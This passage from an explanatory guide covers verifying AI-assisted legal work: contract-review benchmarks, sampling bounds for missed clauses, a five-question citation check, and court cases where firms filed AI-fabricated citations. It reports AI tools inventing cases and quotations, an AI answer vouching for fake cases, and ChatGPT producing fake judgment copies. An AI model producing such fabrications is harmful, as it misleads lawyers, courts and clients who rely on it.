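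The data-extraction part of the Vals test had 30 questions about 29 documents. The tools scored between 64.0% and 75.1%, and the lawyers scored 71.1%. The hardest question asked for 40 facts from three credit agreements. The best tool got 61.7% of them right and the lawyers got 39.2%, so a human reading can't be assumed to be complete and correct either. The tools were products from early 2025, and vendors could withdraw their results before publication, as LexisNexis did.

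Two vendors have published their own tests, and the results favour the kind of product each sells. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026* (2026) covers 11 AI systems, 21 guidelines and 3,282 reviews. According to Artificial Lawyer's *What Legal AI Benchmarks Reveal That Model Names Don’t* (2026), general-purpose models often found the right topic without recognising that the clause fell short of the required standard. For example, a contract may have an assignment clause that doesn't give the client the right it needs to assign without anyone's consent. Harvey's *Contract Intelligence Benchmark* reports that lawyers using its review tables outscored lawyers or models working alone by 5% or more.

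Fewer tests measure whether a model notices a missing protection without being asked about it. Roy Choudhury and colleagues made more than 7,500 altered contracts, some with important terms removed, and found that models often missed subtle flaws. The four models they tested were small or are now old, and the removals were artificial. A lawyer can avoid relying on a model to notice what is missing by asking about each protection by name.

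None of these results applies directly to the purchase of a company. *From Data Room to Report* (2026) points out that CUAD and similar collections consist of individual English contracts, whereas a data room, the online folder that a seller opens to a buyer's lawyers, contains many kinds of document. A test on single contracts can't measure how often a tool overlooks an amendment in another file. Newer models may miss less than those tested, but they may also have been trained on CUAD's contracts and answers, which would inflate their scores.

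### The procedure

The following steps address the errors in these tests, but no study has tested the procedure as a whole.

1. **Fix the list of questions before opening the analysis.** Define what counts as a yes. "Is there a change-of-control clause?" is too vague. CUAD's version asks whether a party can terminate, or must give consent or receive notice, if the other party merges, sells its shares or transfers most of its business. The list should also include every protection the client needs and the standard it must meet.
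2. **Match each contract with its schedules and amendments.** If the tool never received an amendment, its answer describes an outdated contract.
3. **Do a support check on each quoted clause.** Find the quotation in the contract, read the whole clause, look up its defined terms and follow its cross-references. Then check whether an amendment changed it. Start with amounts and obligations, where the models in *LegalHalluLens* did worst.
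4. **Search the full text for alternative wordings.** For a change of control, try "merger", "ownership", "voting", "shares", "successor" and "operation of law". For a most-favoured-nation clause, try "no less favo", which finds both the British and the American spelling, and "any other customer". Search the contracts with a quoted clause too, because there may be a second one. Scanned pages need searchable text first.
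5. **Read a random sample of the contracts still reported as lacking the clause.** Read each one in full, with its attachments.

The searches and the sample both check coverage. The reviewer needs the sample because a search finds only the wordings they thought of. For a single important contract, the reviewer can read the whole text instead of sampling.

### How many "no" answers to read

Suppose the tool reports a change-of-control clause in 600 of the 2,600 contracts, and the searches find no others. The lawyers read 150 of the remaining 2,000, chosen at random, and find no missed clause.

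If a share *p* of the 2,000 answers is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen contracts include no miss is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the largest share of wrong answers still reasonably compatible with a sample that has no misses. The bound is roughly 3 divided by *n*, a shortcut called the rule of three. For a sample of 150 contracts with no misses, it is 3/150, or 2%, so the tool may still have missed up to about 40 clauses among the 2,000.

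| Contracts read, with no miss found | 95% upper bound | Missed clauses possible among 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | About 200 |
| 60 | 5% | About 100 |
| 150 | 2% | About 40 |
| 300 | 1% | About 20 |

Finding no missed clauses in a random sample of 30 contracts is therefore weak evidence that the analysis is complete. If the tool had missed 100 clauses, a sample of that size would contain none of them about 21% of the time, while a sample of 150 would contain none less than 0.1% of the time. Tekin gives a similar warning about clauses reported where none exist. His model made no such error on the 19 contracts without a governing-law clause, but with so few contracts the true error rate could still be as high as 16.8%.

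If the lawyers notice only 80% of the missed clauses in the contracts they read, the 2% bound rises to 2.5%, or about 50 contracts. A second lawyer could reread some of the sample to see whether the first overlooked anything. The bound applies only to the question the lawyers checked, so a clean result for change-of-control clauses is no evidence about whether the analysis missed liability caps.

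If the lawyers find one missed clause among the 150, the upper bound rises to about 3%, or some 60 contracts. They should search all 2,000 for the wording the tool missed, correct the table, and draw a new sample from the remaining contracts. They should also look at why the tool missed it. If the contract was a poor scan, for example, the other scanned contracts need a larger sample of their own.

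Missing forty clauses in small contracts might matter less than missing one that lets the largest customer leave. The lawyers should therefore read the most valuable contracts in full, whatever the table shows, and sample only from the rest.

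## How to check the citations and quotations in a legal draft

A contract analysis usually has one source for each answer, but a brief has a separate source for every case it cites. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) describe one brief with more than 1,000 citations. A reviewer has to find the judgment behind each citation and read the part that the brief relies on.

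One false citation in their study reads *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993). The numbers mean that the judgment begins on page 348 of volume 995 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series, and that the relevant passage is on pages 352 and 353. The brackets give the court and the year. Nothing looks wrong, but the judgment at 995 F.2d 348 is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

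Invented citations usually have a plausible name and a correct format, so neither is evidence that a citation is real. Other details can be just as convincing. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, notes that the brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, named a real judge as one of those who had decided an invented case.

The reviewer asks questions 1 to 4 about each citation and question 5 about the whole argument:

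1. Does the case exist under that citation?
2. Are the quoted words in it, at that page?
3. Does it support the proposition, as something the court decided?
4. Is it still good law?
5. Which adverse authority does the draft leave out?

According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the legal database Lexis sorts false citations into four types:

| False citation | What exposes it |
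|---|---|
| Wholly invented case | Question 1: neither the name nor the number leads to it |
| Case name with another case's number | Question 1: the number leads to a different case |
| Invented quotation from a real case | Question 2: the words are not in the judgment |
| Real case that says something else | Question 3: the court decided a different point, or the opposite |

### Does the case exist under that citation?

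The reviewer looks up the citation number and compares the name, court and year with the draft. If a different case appears, the reviewer searches for the name alone. If the named case exists under another number, the reviewer can correct the number and continue checking against the real judgment. If the case doesn't turn up anywhere, it was probably invented. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a government filing that cited *Taylor v. Hott* in an immigration case. The judge found a commercial arbitration case at the cited number and could find no Sixth Circuit case called *Taylor v. Hott*.

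Citations of legislation need the same check. The library of the Law Society, the solicitors' body for England and Wales, received an enquiry about a citation that seemed to combine a British law's number with a Maltese law's title.

One failed search does not prove that a case is invented. Liu and colleagues' test set contained 132 genuine citations that returned no result in CourtListener, a large free database. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) suggests also checking the docket, the court's own list of filings in a case.

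A search hit does not prove the case is real. Courts name invented cases when they discipline lawyers for citing them, so the names appear in genuine judgments on Lexis and Westlaw, the two main paid databases. UNC Law Library reports that both have occasionally linked an invented case to a real case with the same number. The reviewer has to open the cited judgment itself.

A chatbot cannot replace this step. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026), a lawyer reports that Google's AI answers described many of the fabricated cases he had cited as real. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, when the court in *Mata* questioned the lawyers' citations, they filed copies of the judgments, which ChatGPT had also written.

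### Are the quoted words in it, at that page?

The reviewer searches the judgment for three or four distinctive words from the quotation. If nothing appears, the reviewer tries another phrase, because brackets in the quotation or scanning errors in the judgment can prevent a match. After finding the passage, the reviewer compares it with the quotation word by word.

Elrod observes that AI errors in court filings are now often false quotations from real cases, which are harder to recognise than fake cases. The brief before her court contained 16 suspect quotations.

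Small changes to a quotation or citation can matter as much as inventing one. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, 2026), a government brief quoted an earlier judgment as holding that a court's review "is limited to" the record the agency had before it. The judgment says "typically limited", in a passage explaining an exception. The same brief cited page 296 of a judgment that ends on page 295.

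Free copies of judgments often lack the printed page numbers. In a test by Liu and colleagues, 19.9% of the judgments the software retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Checking a cited page number may therefore require a paid database or a law library.

### Does it support the proposition?

A holding is a court's ruling on a point it had to decide. Judgments also contain remarks on other points (dicta), summaries of the parties' arguments, and dissents by judges who disagreed with the result. A quotation from any of these can be accurate without stating the law. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) point out in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* that checking whether a source exists will not reveal that a draft has presented dicta or a dissent as controlling law.

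The reviewer should establish who is speaking in the cited passage and which side won, then write the court's ruling in one sentence before rereading the draft's account of it. This makes it harder to read the draft's claim into the judgment. In *United States v. Farris* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, 2026), a brief claimed that the court in a cited case had reversed an increased sentence, but that court had upheld the increase.

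A rule may also be real but not apply to the client. Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of someone who loses a federal civil case against a government department and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A real rule sets a 30-day deadline, but its next paragraph allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

Real authorities are often misused. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them (42%), someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it did not support. Demir also gave six text-generating models passages from judgments, each with a list of possible holdings for a cited case and the option "none of these". In the 1,670 items where no listed holding was correct, the models still chose one 38% to 86% of the time. The models could not look up the cases and used low reasoning settings,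 so these are not error rates for finished briefs. But the results suggest how a draft comes to cite the nearest available case when none fits.

### Is it still good law?

A judgment can pass the first three checks and still be useless because a higher court reversed it, a later court overruled it or the legislature changed the rule. Lawyers check for this with a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing a case and flags those that treat it negatively. Shepard's on Lexis and KeyCite on Westlaw are the best known. According to Liu and colleagues, CourtListener has no such information.

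The reviewer should open any flagged decision, because it may have rejected the cited case on a point the brief does not use. For legislation, the reviewer needs the version in force on the date that matters to the client.

### Adverse authority that the draft omits

The first four questions are support checks, which are not designed to find a case that the draft leaves out. An instruction to argue for one side makes such omissions likely. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3, a lawyer must tell the court about directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction if the lawyer knows of it and the other side has not disclosed it. Taranukhin and Shwartz say that a draft can argue for changing the law as long as it states the current law accurately and discloses contrary authority.

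The fact list for this coverage check is a list of authorities. Before opening the draft, the reviewer writes the legal question in neutral terms and lists the leading cases from a textbook or database. The reviewer then searches for authority supporting the opponent's proposition, as if preparing the opponent's brief. The citator can also show which later decisions declined to follow the draft's cases, and a dissent or the lower court's judgment may cite more authority for the other side. Unlike a contract, case law is too large to read in full, so the reviewer can reasonably stop when new searches keep returning the same cases.

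Tallies of AI errors in court give little evidence of how often these omissions happen. Charlotin's database classifies fabricated, misquoted and misrepresented material, so a brief that only omits a controlling case would not normally appear in it.

### Four citations worked through

In this invented case, a homeowner is suing a builder over a hidden leak in a roof he finished 11 years ago. Her lawyer's AI draft argues that the time limit for suing starts on the day the owner discovers the defect. It cites four cases from the state's law reports (S.R.), each with a quotation.

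| Citation in the draft | Does it exist? | Is the quotation there? | Does it support the proposition? | Is it good law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hollis v. Brandt Roofing*, 212 S.R. 418 (2012) | No. The number leads to a tax case, and the name leads nowhere. | No judgment to search | No judgment to read | No judgment to look up |
| *Marden v. Oakes*, 187 S.R. 95 (2004) | Yes, but at 178 S.R. 59. The draft's number leads to a divorce. | Yes | Yes | No. *Teller* overruled it. |
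| *Teller v. Quay Construction*, 240 S.R. 310 (2016) | Yes | No | Partly. Time runs from when a careful owner would have found a hidden defect. | Yes |
| *Pruett v. Lindqvist Homes*, 196 S.R. 77 (2009) | Yes | Yes | No. The words come from the dissent. | Yes, but the majority's ruling favours builders. |

A reviewer who checked only whether the cases exist would delete *Hollis*, correct the number for *Marden*, and file a brief that relies on an overruled case, an invented quotation and a dissent. After the full check, only *Teller* is left. The lawyer can quote its actual words, but now has to show when a careful owner would have noticed the leak.

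For the coverage check, the lawyer searches for cases that a builder would cite and finds *Garrow v. Stanhope Builders* (2021). In it, the state's highest court barred all claims brought more than ten years after completion, even for hidden defects. *Garrow* mentions none of the four cases in the draft, so checking those would not have led to it. The lawyer has to disclose it, and the homeowner will probably lose unless the lawyer can distinguish it.

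### Errors that enter after the check

A check applies only to the version that the reviewer read, and errors can enter a brief later in several ways.

**Late edits.** Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* reports that a lawyer added more citations from ChatGPT to a brief and again did not check them. The lawyer in *Fivehouse* said he had accidentally saved another document over his draft, used AI to catch up, and did not go back to verify the quotations.

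**Corrections and polishing by AI.** *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a case in which a law clerk caught invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented.

Even asking a model to format a brief or improve its prose is risky, because a model that rewrites a page generates all of it again, including the quotations. It may replace a judge's awkward phrase with a smoother one. The lawyer in *Fletcher* claimed that she had used AI only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs, but the court did not believe her, so her case is not evidence that formatting caused the errors.

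**Copied text.** A Texas lawyer reused an earlier template without verifying its citations, and a court made him and his clients pay nearly $30,000 in fees, according to UIC Law Library. In the Oregon case covered by The Volokh Conspiracy, staff copied citations and some wording from a web page. A colleague's paragraph can contain the same errors, and an old brief may cite cases that courts have since overruled.

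It is safest to check citations after all other editing is finished. If anyone changes the text afterwards, the reviewer can find the changes with a word processor's compare function, then recheck every new or altered citation, quotation and proposition.

### How often legal research tools err

Legal research tools search a collection of judgments and give the results to a language model, which writes an answer from them. This should reduce invented cases, but the model can still misread a real one. In Magesh and colleagues' 2024 tests, cited by Demir, commercial tools of this kind hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Those results are now mainly of historical interest because the products and their models have changed.

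In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* study of legal research compared lawyers with Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT on 200 questions about American law. The four products' overall scores were within four points of each other, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Alexi's press release on Business Wire puts the product's accuracy at 80% and the lawyers' at 71%. An answer counted as accurate only if it had no incorrect elements, so roughly one in five of Alexi's answers contained an error.

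Neither Westlaw nor Lexis was among the four. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) notes that key vendors did not take part and that at least one that did kept its results private. The study therefore gives no current error rate for the most widely used databases, but their AI tools still make mistakes. The false quotations in *Farris* came from a draft written with Westlaw's CoCounsel. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender says that AI answers from Westlaw and Lexis often cite cases that do not support the stated principle.

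Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting requests and measured the share of citations that were false. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or its name and number did not match. The share fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a late-2025 model and the newest tested. These figures do not include false quotations or misstated holdings.

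Even a low error rate per citation adds up over a whole brief. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have about a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation at the lower rate (1 − (1 − 0.0123)²⁰) and about a 74% chance at the higher rate.

### Checking by the other side and the court

Opposing lawyers have good reason to check citations. Barago describes several courts that ordered lawyers who filed false citations to pay what the other side spent dealing with the errors, including just over $8,000 in one Oregon appeal. Opponents who miss the errors may not be compensated. A California court imposed a $10,000 sanction but did not award the money to the opposing lawyers, who had apparently not noticed the problem until the court raised it. In March 2026, a federal appeals court said that opposing counsel's failure to catch false citations "also gives us pause".

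Barago advises lawyers who find false citations in the other side's filing to list them in a table, then either raise them in their response or first ask for a correction and tell the court if none is made. In the Oregon case covered by The Volokh Conspiracy, the lawyer ignored an email and a footnote about his citations for seven months, until the judges questioned him in person. Elrod says that a lawyer who finds such errors in their own filing should alert the court immediately and ask to file a corrected brief.

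Judges also find errors themselves. In *Farris*, the brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", made the court suspicious, and it then found three false quotations. It ordered the lawyer to supply a copy of every cited authority from Westlaw or Lexis. A reviewer who saves each judgment while checking will already have copies if a court asks for them.

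## Fabricated citations in filings by large law firms

Large law firms have good legal databases, junior staff who can check citations and, increasingly, written rules on using AI. Several firms have still submitted filings containing invented cases and quotations. In two incidents from 2025, courts made the lawyers explain under oath what they had read and what they had assumed, so we can trace how the false citations passed from person to person. Less is known about three other incidents, but they involved some of the same failures.

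### An outline passed between two firms

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, the firms Ellis George and K&L Gates represented a woman suing an insurance company. In April 2025 they wrote a ten-page brief arguing that the company had no good reason to withhold certain documents. The brief went to a special master, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle that dispute. He later found that about nine of its 27 citations were wrong in some way and that at least two of the cited authorities did not exist. According to his order and the lawyers' declarations, filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), the brief came together in four steps:

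1. A senior lawyer at Ellis George, who was busy preparing for a trial, emailed an outline of the arguments to two lawyers at K&L Gates. He had researched it with CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool and Google's Gemini but did not tell them so.
2. An associate at K&L Gates wrote the brief. He verified the cases that he had found himself on Westlaw, but he believed that someone had already checked the ones in the outline.
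3. A partner at K&L Gates read the draft and commented on the request and the factual examples. He did not check the citations, because he presumed that this would happen before filing.
4. Ellis George took responsibility for finalising and filing the brief. Its senior lawyer assumed that someone had done a thorough citation check, but nobody had.

The associate evidently knew how to check citations and checked those from his own research. He didn't check the ones he was sent because he had once worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards. The partner had worked with the senior lawyer for years and trusted him too. Their trust may have been justified for research the senior lawyer had done by hand, but his reputation was no evidence that citations from software were accurate. Neither the associate nor the partner knew that some of the citations came from software.

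K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using CoCounsel until they had completed the firm's own training, and neither of the two K&L Gates lawyers involved had access. The rule could not stop them from receiving AI-generated research by email. A firm that receives an outline from another firm, a client or an expert should look up every citation in it, whether or not anyone mentions AI.

### Corrected filings that still held errors

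The special master wanted to read some of the cases cited in the *Lacey* brief. He couldn't find one of them, *Booth v. Allstate*, and a long quotation attributed to another, *National Steel Products*, was not in the judgment. At about four o'clock on the day the brief was filed, he emailed the lawyers about both citations.

Two hours later they filed a new version that replaced both citations but still contained about half a dozen AI errors. The associate's covering email said that the two citations had been "inadvertently included". It did not mention AI, which he did not yet know had been used. The K&L Gates partner later said he had believed that the problem was probably limited to those two citations and had come from trouble formatting and uploading the brief.

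The lawyers treated the special master's email as a full list of the errors, although he had looked up only some of the cases. Finding two false citations among a few checked makes the others more suspect. The lawyers should have rechecked all 27 citations before filing anything else.

An earlier replacement filing that day should also have worried them. Ellis George had filed a second version to fix the position of some screenshots, and a string of random letters had appeared in the middle of its false *National Steel* quotation. The senior lawyer attributed this to a typing error and a technical glitch. Before that filing, his legal assistant had noticed that the team was working from several drafts. The lawyers later realised that nobody had thoroughly checked any of the drafts.

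The corrections also contained errors. The third version attributed a different sentence to page 489 of *National Steel*. The sentence is genuine, but the special master found it on page 483. He then ordered one of the senior lawyers to review every citation personally. Three lawyers submitted sworn lists of errors, and all three gave the page as 477. The Ellis George lawyer had compared his findings with his colleagues', so the lists' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent checks would be.

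Gordon Rees, a firm with about 1,800 lawyers, responded even less carefully to warnings when it represented a creditor in the bankruptcy of Jackson Hospital in Alabama. Above the Law reports that the judge found "pervasive inaccurate, misleading, and fabricated citations, quotations, and representations of legal authority" in one of the firm's filings. According to Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations*, he later called the use of AI particularly egregious because the hospital, its lender and the court had repeatedly pointed out serious flaws in the creditor's arguments and authorities.

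Gordon Rees at first disputed the accusation, calling the alleged fabrications "minor citation or paraphrasing errors" in a filing that it later withdrew, Bloomberg Law reported. In October 2025, the firm admitted that its attorney had lied to the court when she denied that anyone had used generative AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gordon Rees Admits AI Misuse in Hospital Bankruptcy, Repays Fees* (2025). She told the judge that she had not personally used AI to prepare the filing but had known that it was used.

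A firm can confirm or rule out an accusation like this without knowing whether anyone used AI. Someone who did not work on the brief can look up each disputed citation and see whether the case and the quotation exist. Asking the author is less reliable, because the author may not know where the citations came from or, as here, may not tell the truth.

### Edits and signatures without a check

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the firm Butler Snow defended a former head of Alabama's prison system in a prisoner's lawsuit. In May 2025, the firm filed two procedural motions that contained five false citations in total. The *Sanctions Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama describes what each lawyer did.

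A lawyer in the firm's civil rights group drafted both motions and sent them to a partner. The partner wanted to support the arguments that a deposition need not wait for other disputes about evidence and that standard-form objections are ineffective. He asked ChatGPT for cases and added them without looking them up. The drafter read the additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motions. He told the court that he did not typically check citations his supervisors added.

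The group's leader did not read the first motion. He scanned the second, focusing on the facts and headings, and approved it within about 15 minutes. He explained that his group expects whoever adds an authority to make sure it is accurate. He would not have expected the drafter to recheck a senior lawyer's work.

That division of labour saves time, but it gives each citation only one check. If the person who adds a citation skips that check, nobody else is responsible for catching the omission. The group's process was weakest for late additions by senior lawyers, because the person best placed to question those additions was a subordinate who had been told, in effect, that this was not his job.

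The judge wrote that even a spot check would quickly have revealed the problem. In the first motion, the partner's additions appeared as tracked changes, so the drafter could see exactly which text was new. Four of the citations in that motion were false, and looking up any one of them would have exposed the problem. In the second motion, the additions were in plain text, but the drafter could have found them with the word processor's compare function.

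The signature blocks of the two motions named five lawyers, but two of them had not helped write or review either motion. One was only copied on the emails, and the drafter had listed the other by mistake. A long signature block can therefore make a filing look more thoroughly reviewed than it was.

The same thing happened in *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a product liability case in Wyoming. In January 2025, a lawyer at Morgan & Morgan, the 42nd largest American law firm by headcount (LawNext, 2025), used the firm's in-house AI tool to draft motions that cited nine cases, eight of them fictitious (Midpage, *Wadsworth v. Walmart Inc*, 2025). The motions also carried the names of his supervisor and of local counsel, a lawyer from another firm who was assisting in the case. Both had let him use their signatures, but according to the Alabama order, neither received a copy before filing.

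The Wyoming judge fined them anyway. In his order, quoted by Justia, he wrote that lawyers' duty to check their sources "remains unchanged" as they adopt AI. The motion carried three signatures, but it was one person's work and nobody had checked it. A supervisor could have provided a second check by reading the motion and opening the cases before signing.

### Written policies without a recorded check

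Butler Snow had warned all its lawyers about AI in June 2023. Its policy required them to get written permission from a practice group leader to use it for research, and to check the results fully by traditional methods. In January 2025 it added a rule that the responsible lawyer must verify everything CoCounsel produced. The partner in *Johnson* knew about the limits and admitted he had not followed them.

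The group leader told the court that he had never received a request to use ChatGPT. This could mean that nobody in the group used it, or that someone used it without asking, and he had no way to tell which. The firm's policy also gave the drafter no way to see before filing whether the partner had checked what he had added. If the firm had required a list of citations naming the person who opened each judgment, five entries would have been blank and needed explaining, unless the partner had filled them in falsely.

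After the errors came to light, Butler Snow said it would introduce a review before each filing to confirm that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. It also said it needed to make clear that junior lawyers must verify anything they sign, even if a senior lawyer sent it to them. The second change addresses the drafter's reason for not checking, which the original AI policy did not address.

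Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious American firms, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case connected with Prince Group. The motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a nonexistent case, according to Legal Cheek (2026). In a letter to the judge dated April 18, 2026, the co-head of the firm's restructuring group said the errors included AI hallucinations.

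The letter said the firm had "comprehensive policies and training requirements", according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. But the firm had not followed its protocols or properly reviewed the citations, Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports. The firm's standard review before filing, a second opportunity to catch the errors, also missed them, according to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*.

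Haste was probably another factor in these cases. Sullivan & Cromwell's filing was an emergency motion. In *Lacey*, the lawyers were struggling to upload their brief before a noon deadline, and in *Johnson*, the partner returned his changes to the second motion at about 2:45 on a Sunday morning. A firm can't always avoid rushing, but it can leave out any citation nobody has time to look up.

### Who found the errors and what followed

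People outside the firms found the false citations in all five cases. The consequences varied widely:

| Case and firm | Who raised the errors | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| *Lacey* (Ellis George and K&L Gates) | The special master | The firms had to pay $31,100. The special master threw out their briefs and refused their client's requests about the documents. |
| *Johnson* (Butler Snow) | The prisoner's side | The judge publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to licensing authorities. She did not sanction the firm. |
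| *Wadsworth* (Morgan & Morgan) | The defence | The drafter had to pay $3,000 and lost his permission to appear in the case. The other two signatories had to pay $1,000 each. |
| Jackson Hospital (Gordon Rees) | The hospital, its lender and the court | The firm paid more than $55,000 in legal fees. The judge reprimanded the attorney but did not sanction the firm. |
| Prince Group (Sullivan & Cromwell) | The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner | The firm apologised and listed its errors for the judge. |

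The differences partly reflect how the firms and lawyers responded. Gordon Rees avoided further sanctions after voluntarily paying the other side's fees, according to ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees*. The judge in *Johnson* released Butler Snow because it had tried to prevent such errors and had investigated thoroughly. But she also thought the modest fines in earlier cases, including *Wadsworth*, had not deterred other lawyers. The special master in *Lacey* imposed no penalty on individual lawyers, whose admissions and apologies he considered sincere.

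Sullivan & Cromwell also reviewed its other filings in the bankruptcy and found no further errors that it believed came from AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). Its partner called Boies Schiller Flexner to thank the firm and apologise, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports.

Clients can suffer even when they have done nothing wrong. The plaintiff in *Lacey* lost her chance to obtain the disputed documents in that round of the case, even though the special master acknowledged that she was not at fault. Her lawyers argued that the brief had stated the law correctly and that real cases supported the same points. Butler Snow made a similar argument about its motions. Both courts rejected the argument, and the judge in *Johnson* called the existence of real supporting cases "a stroke of pure luck".

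The argument does help explain why reviewers might miss such errors. A lawyer who knows the field will find nothing odd about a false citation attached to a correct statement of law. The partner who commented on the *Lacey* draft could have known privilege law perfectly and still not realised that *Booth v. Allstate* was invented.

### How many cases are known

By late July 2025, Damien Charlotin's database of court cases involving AI hallucinations listed at least 234 cases worldwide, 144 of them in the United States, according to EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* (2025). The public tracker that Demir cited in 2026 listed 2,203. The two totals may not follow exactly the same counting rules, so they don't give a reliable growth rate, but the difference is large enough to leave little doubt that known cases have risen steeply.

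Both totals include AI errors by people who represent themselves, who may have no access to a paid database and no colleague to check their work. Advice based on the failures at Butler Snow or K&L Gates has little relevance to them. To judge how well law firms review their filings, we would need to separate the lawyers' cases from the rest, and then separate large firms' cases from those of lawyers who work alone.

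A single case can involve several false citations, so the total number of cases does not show how many citations were false. *Johnson* involved five in two motions, and *Wadsworth* involved eight. The total may be rising because lawyers are using AI more, reviewing its output less carefully, or both. Opponents and judges may also be looking up more citations because they have read about earlier cases. In that event, the number of known cases could rise even while the number of false citations in court filings fell.

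### Why known cases cannot give a failure rate

Suppose someone wants to know how often lawyers fail to catch a false citation before filing. The number of known cases depends on three quantities:

known cases = faulty drafts × share missed before filing × share of missed errors that become known

The middle quantity is the failure rate of review. A database gives only the result of the multiplication, and very different failure rates can produce the same result. In these invented examples, a database lists 200 cases:

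| Drafts with a false citation | Share missed before filing | Faulty filings | Share that become known | Known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 1% | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| 4,000 | 50% | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| 500 | 80% | 400 | 50% | 200 |

Review catches 99% of the faulty drafts in the first example and 20% in the last. The database would look the same in both, because it has no record of the drafts that reviewers corrected or of the false citations that nobody noticed. The five cases above also can't show how often the firms' own reviews succeed. Outsiders found all the errors in those cases, and an error that a firm catches before filing never becomes a court case.

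The false citations in *Lacey* could easily have gone unnoticed. The two sides filed their briefs at the same time and had no right to reply, so the insurer's lawyers had less reason than usual to look up the other side's cases. The special master wrote that the cited authorities had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him. The only reason he discovered that some did not exist was that he wanted to read more. He had come close to including them in an order, and if he had, later lawyers could have found the invented cases in a genuine judicial decision. The supervising lawyer in *Wadsworth* called the thought of a court adopting invented cases "nauseatingly frightening" in *Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause* (Morgan, 2025).

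The errors that become known are probably not typical either. An opponent can show fairly quickly that a case does not exist. Showing that a real judgment does not support the draft's claim takes longer, and lawyers may disagree about it. Opponents with large budgets can also afford to check more citations. Invented authorities may therefore be overrepresented among known errors, and subtle misreadings underrepresented.

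Measuring the failure rate requires checking filings without waiting for a complaint. After the errors in *Johnson*, Butler Snow hired another firm, Morgan Lewis, to do this kind of check. A team of 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings, dating back to April 2023, from Alabama's federal courts and the federal appeals court above them. The team found no other fabricated citations and no real sources that were irrelevant to the point they were cited for.

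The 330 filings were not a random sample, since they all came from cases involving the same few lawyers. If they had been, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the share of similar filings with such an error at 3/330, or about 0.9%. More importantly, the result describes filings in general, not filings based on AI drafts. The lawyers swore that they had not used public chatbots to generate citations for any other filing. If that is true, most of the drafts probably contained no invented cases, and a clean result is almost no evidence of how well the reviewers would have caught one.

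A firm could measure its own failure rate more directly by planting known errors, as Biro's group did with the messages to patients. It might add one invented case and one altered quotation to each of 50 practice briefs, send them through the usual review and count how many errors the reviewers catch. If some of the errors were presented as one partner's additions, the firm could also learn whether junior lawyers check the work of senior ones.

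## Fabricated references in expert witness reports

Lawyers also file documents written by expert witnesses, specialists such as toxicologists or statisticians who give a court their opinion on a technical question. The expert usually works for one side and submits a report or a declaration (a written statement signed under penalty of perjury) that cites published research.

At least two people normally read an expert's report before the court does, but sometimes neither opens the references. The lawyer reads for the argument, may know little about the subject and assumes the expert chose the references. The expert knows the subject well and may see no need to look up familiar research. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is, but in two cases from 2025 the people involved explained in detail how the errors got through.

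### Two invented articles in *Kohls v. Ellison*

Minnesota restricts the use of deepfakes (realistic fake videos, images or recordings) to influence elections. When a satirist and a state legislator challenged the law, the attorney general's office hired Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, to explain the dangers of deepfakes. His 12-page declaration of November 2024 had 15 citations, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert accused of using AI to fabricate court statement* (2024). Two of the cited articles did not exist, and a third citation named the wrong authors for a real study.

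Hancock's explanation, which Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations* quotes at length, describes four steps:

1. He listed his points in Microsoft Word and typed "[cite]" where he still had to add a reference.
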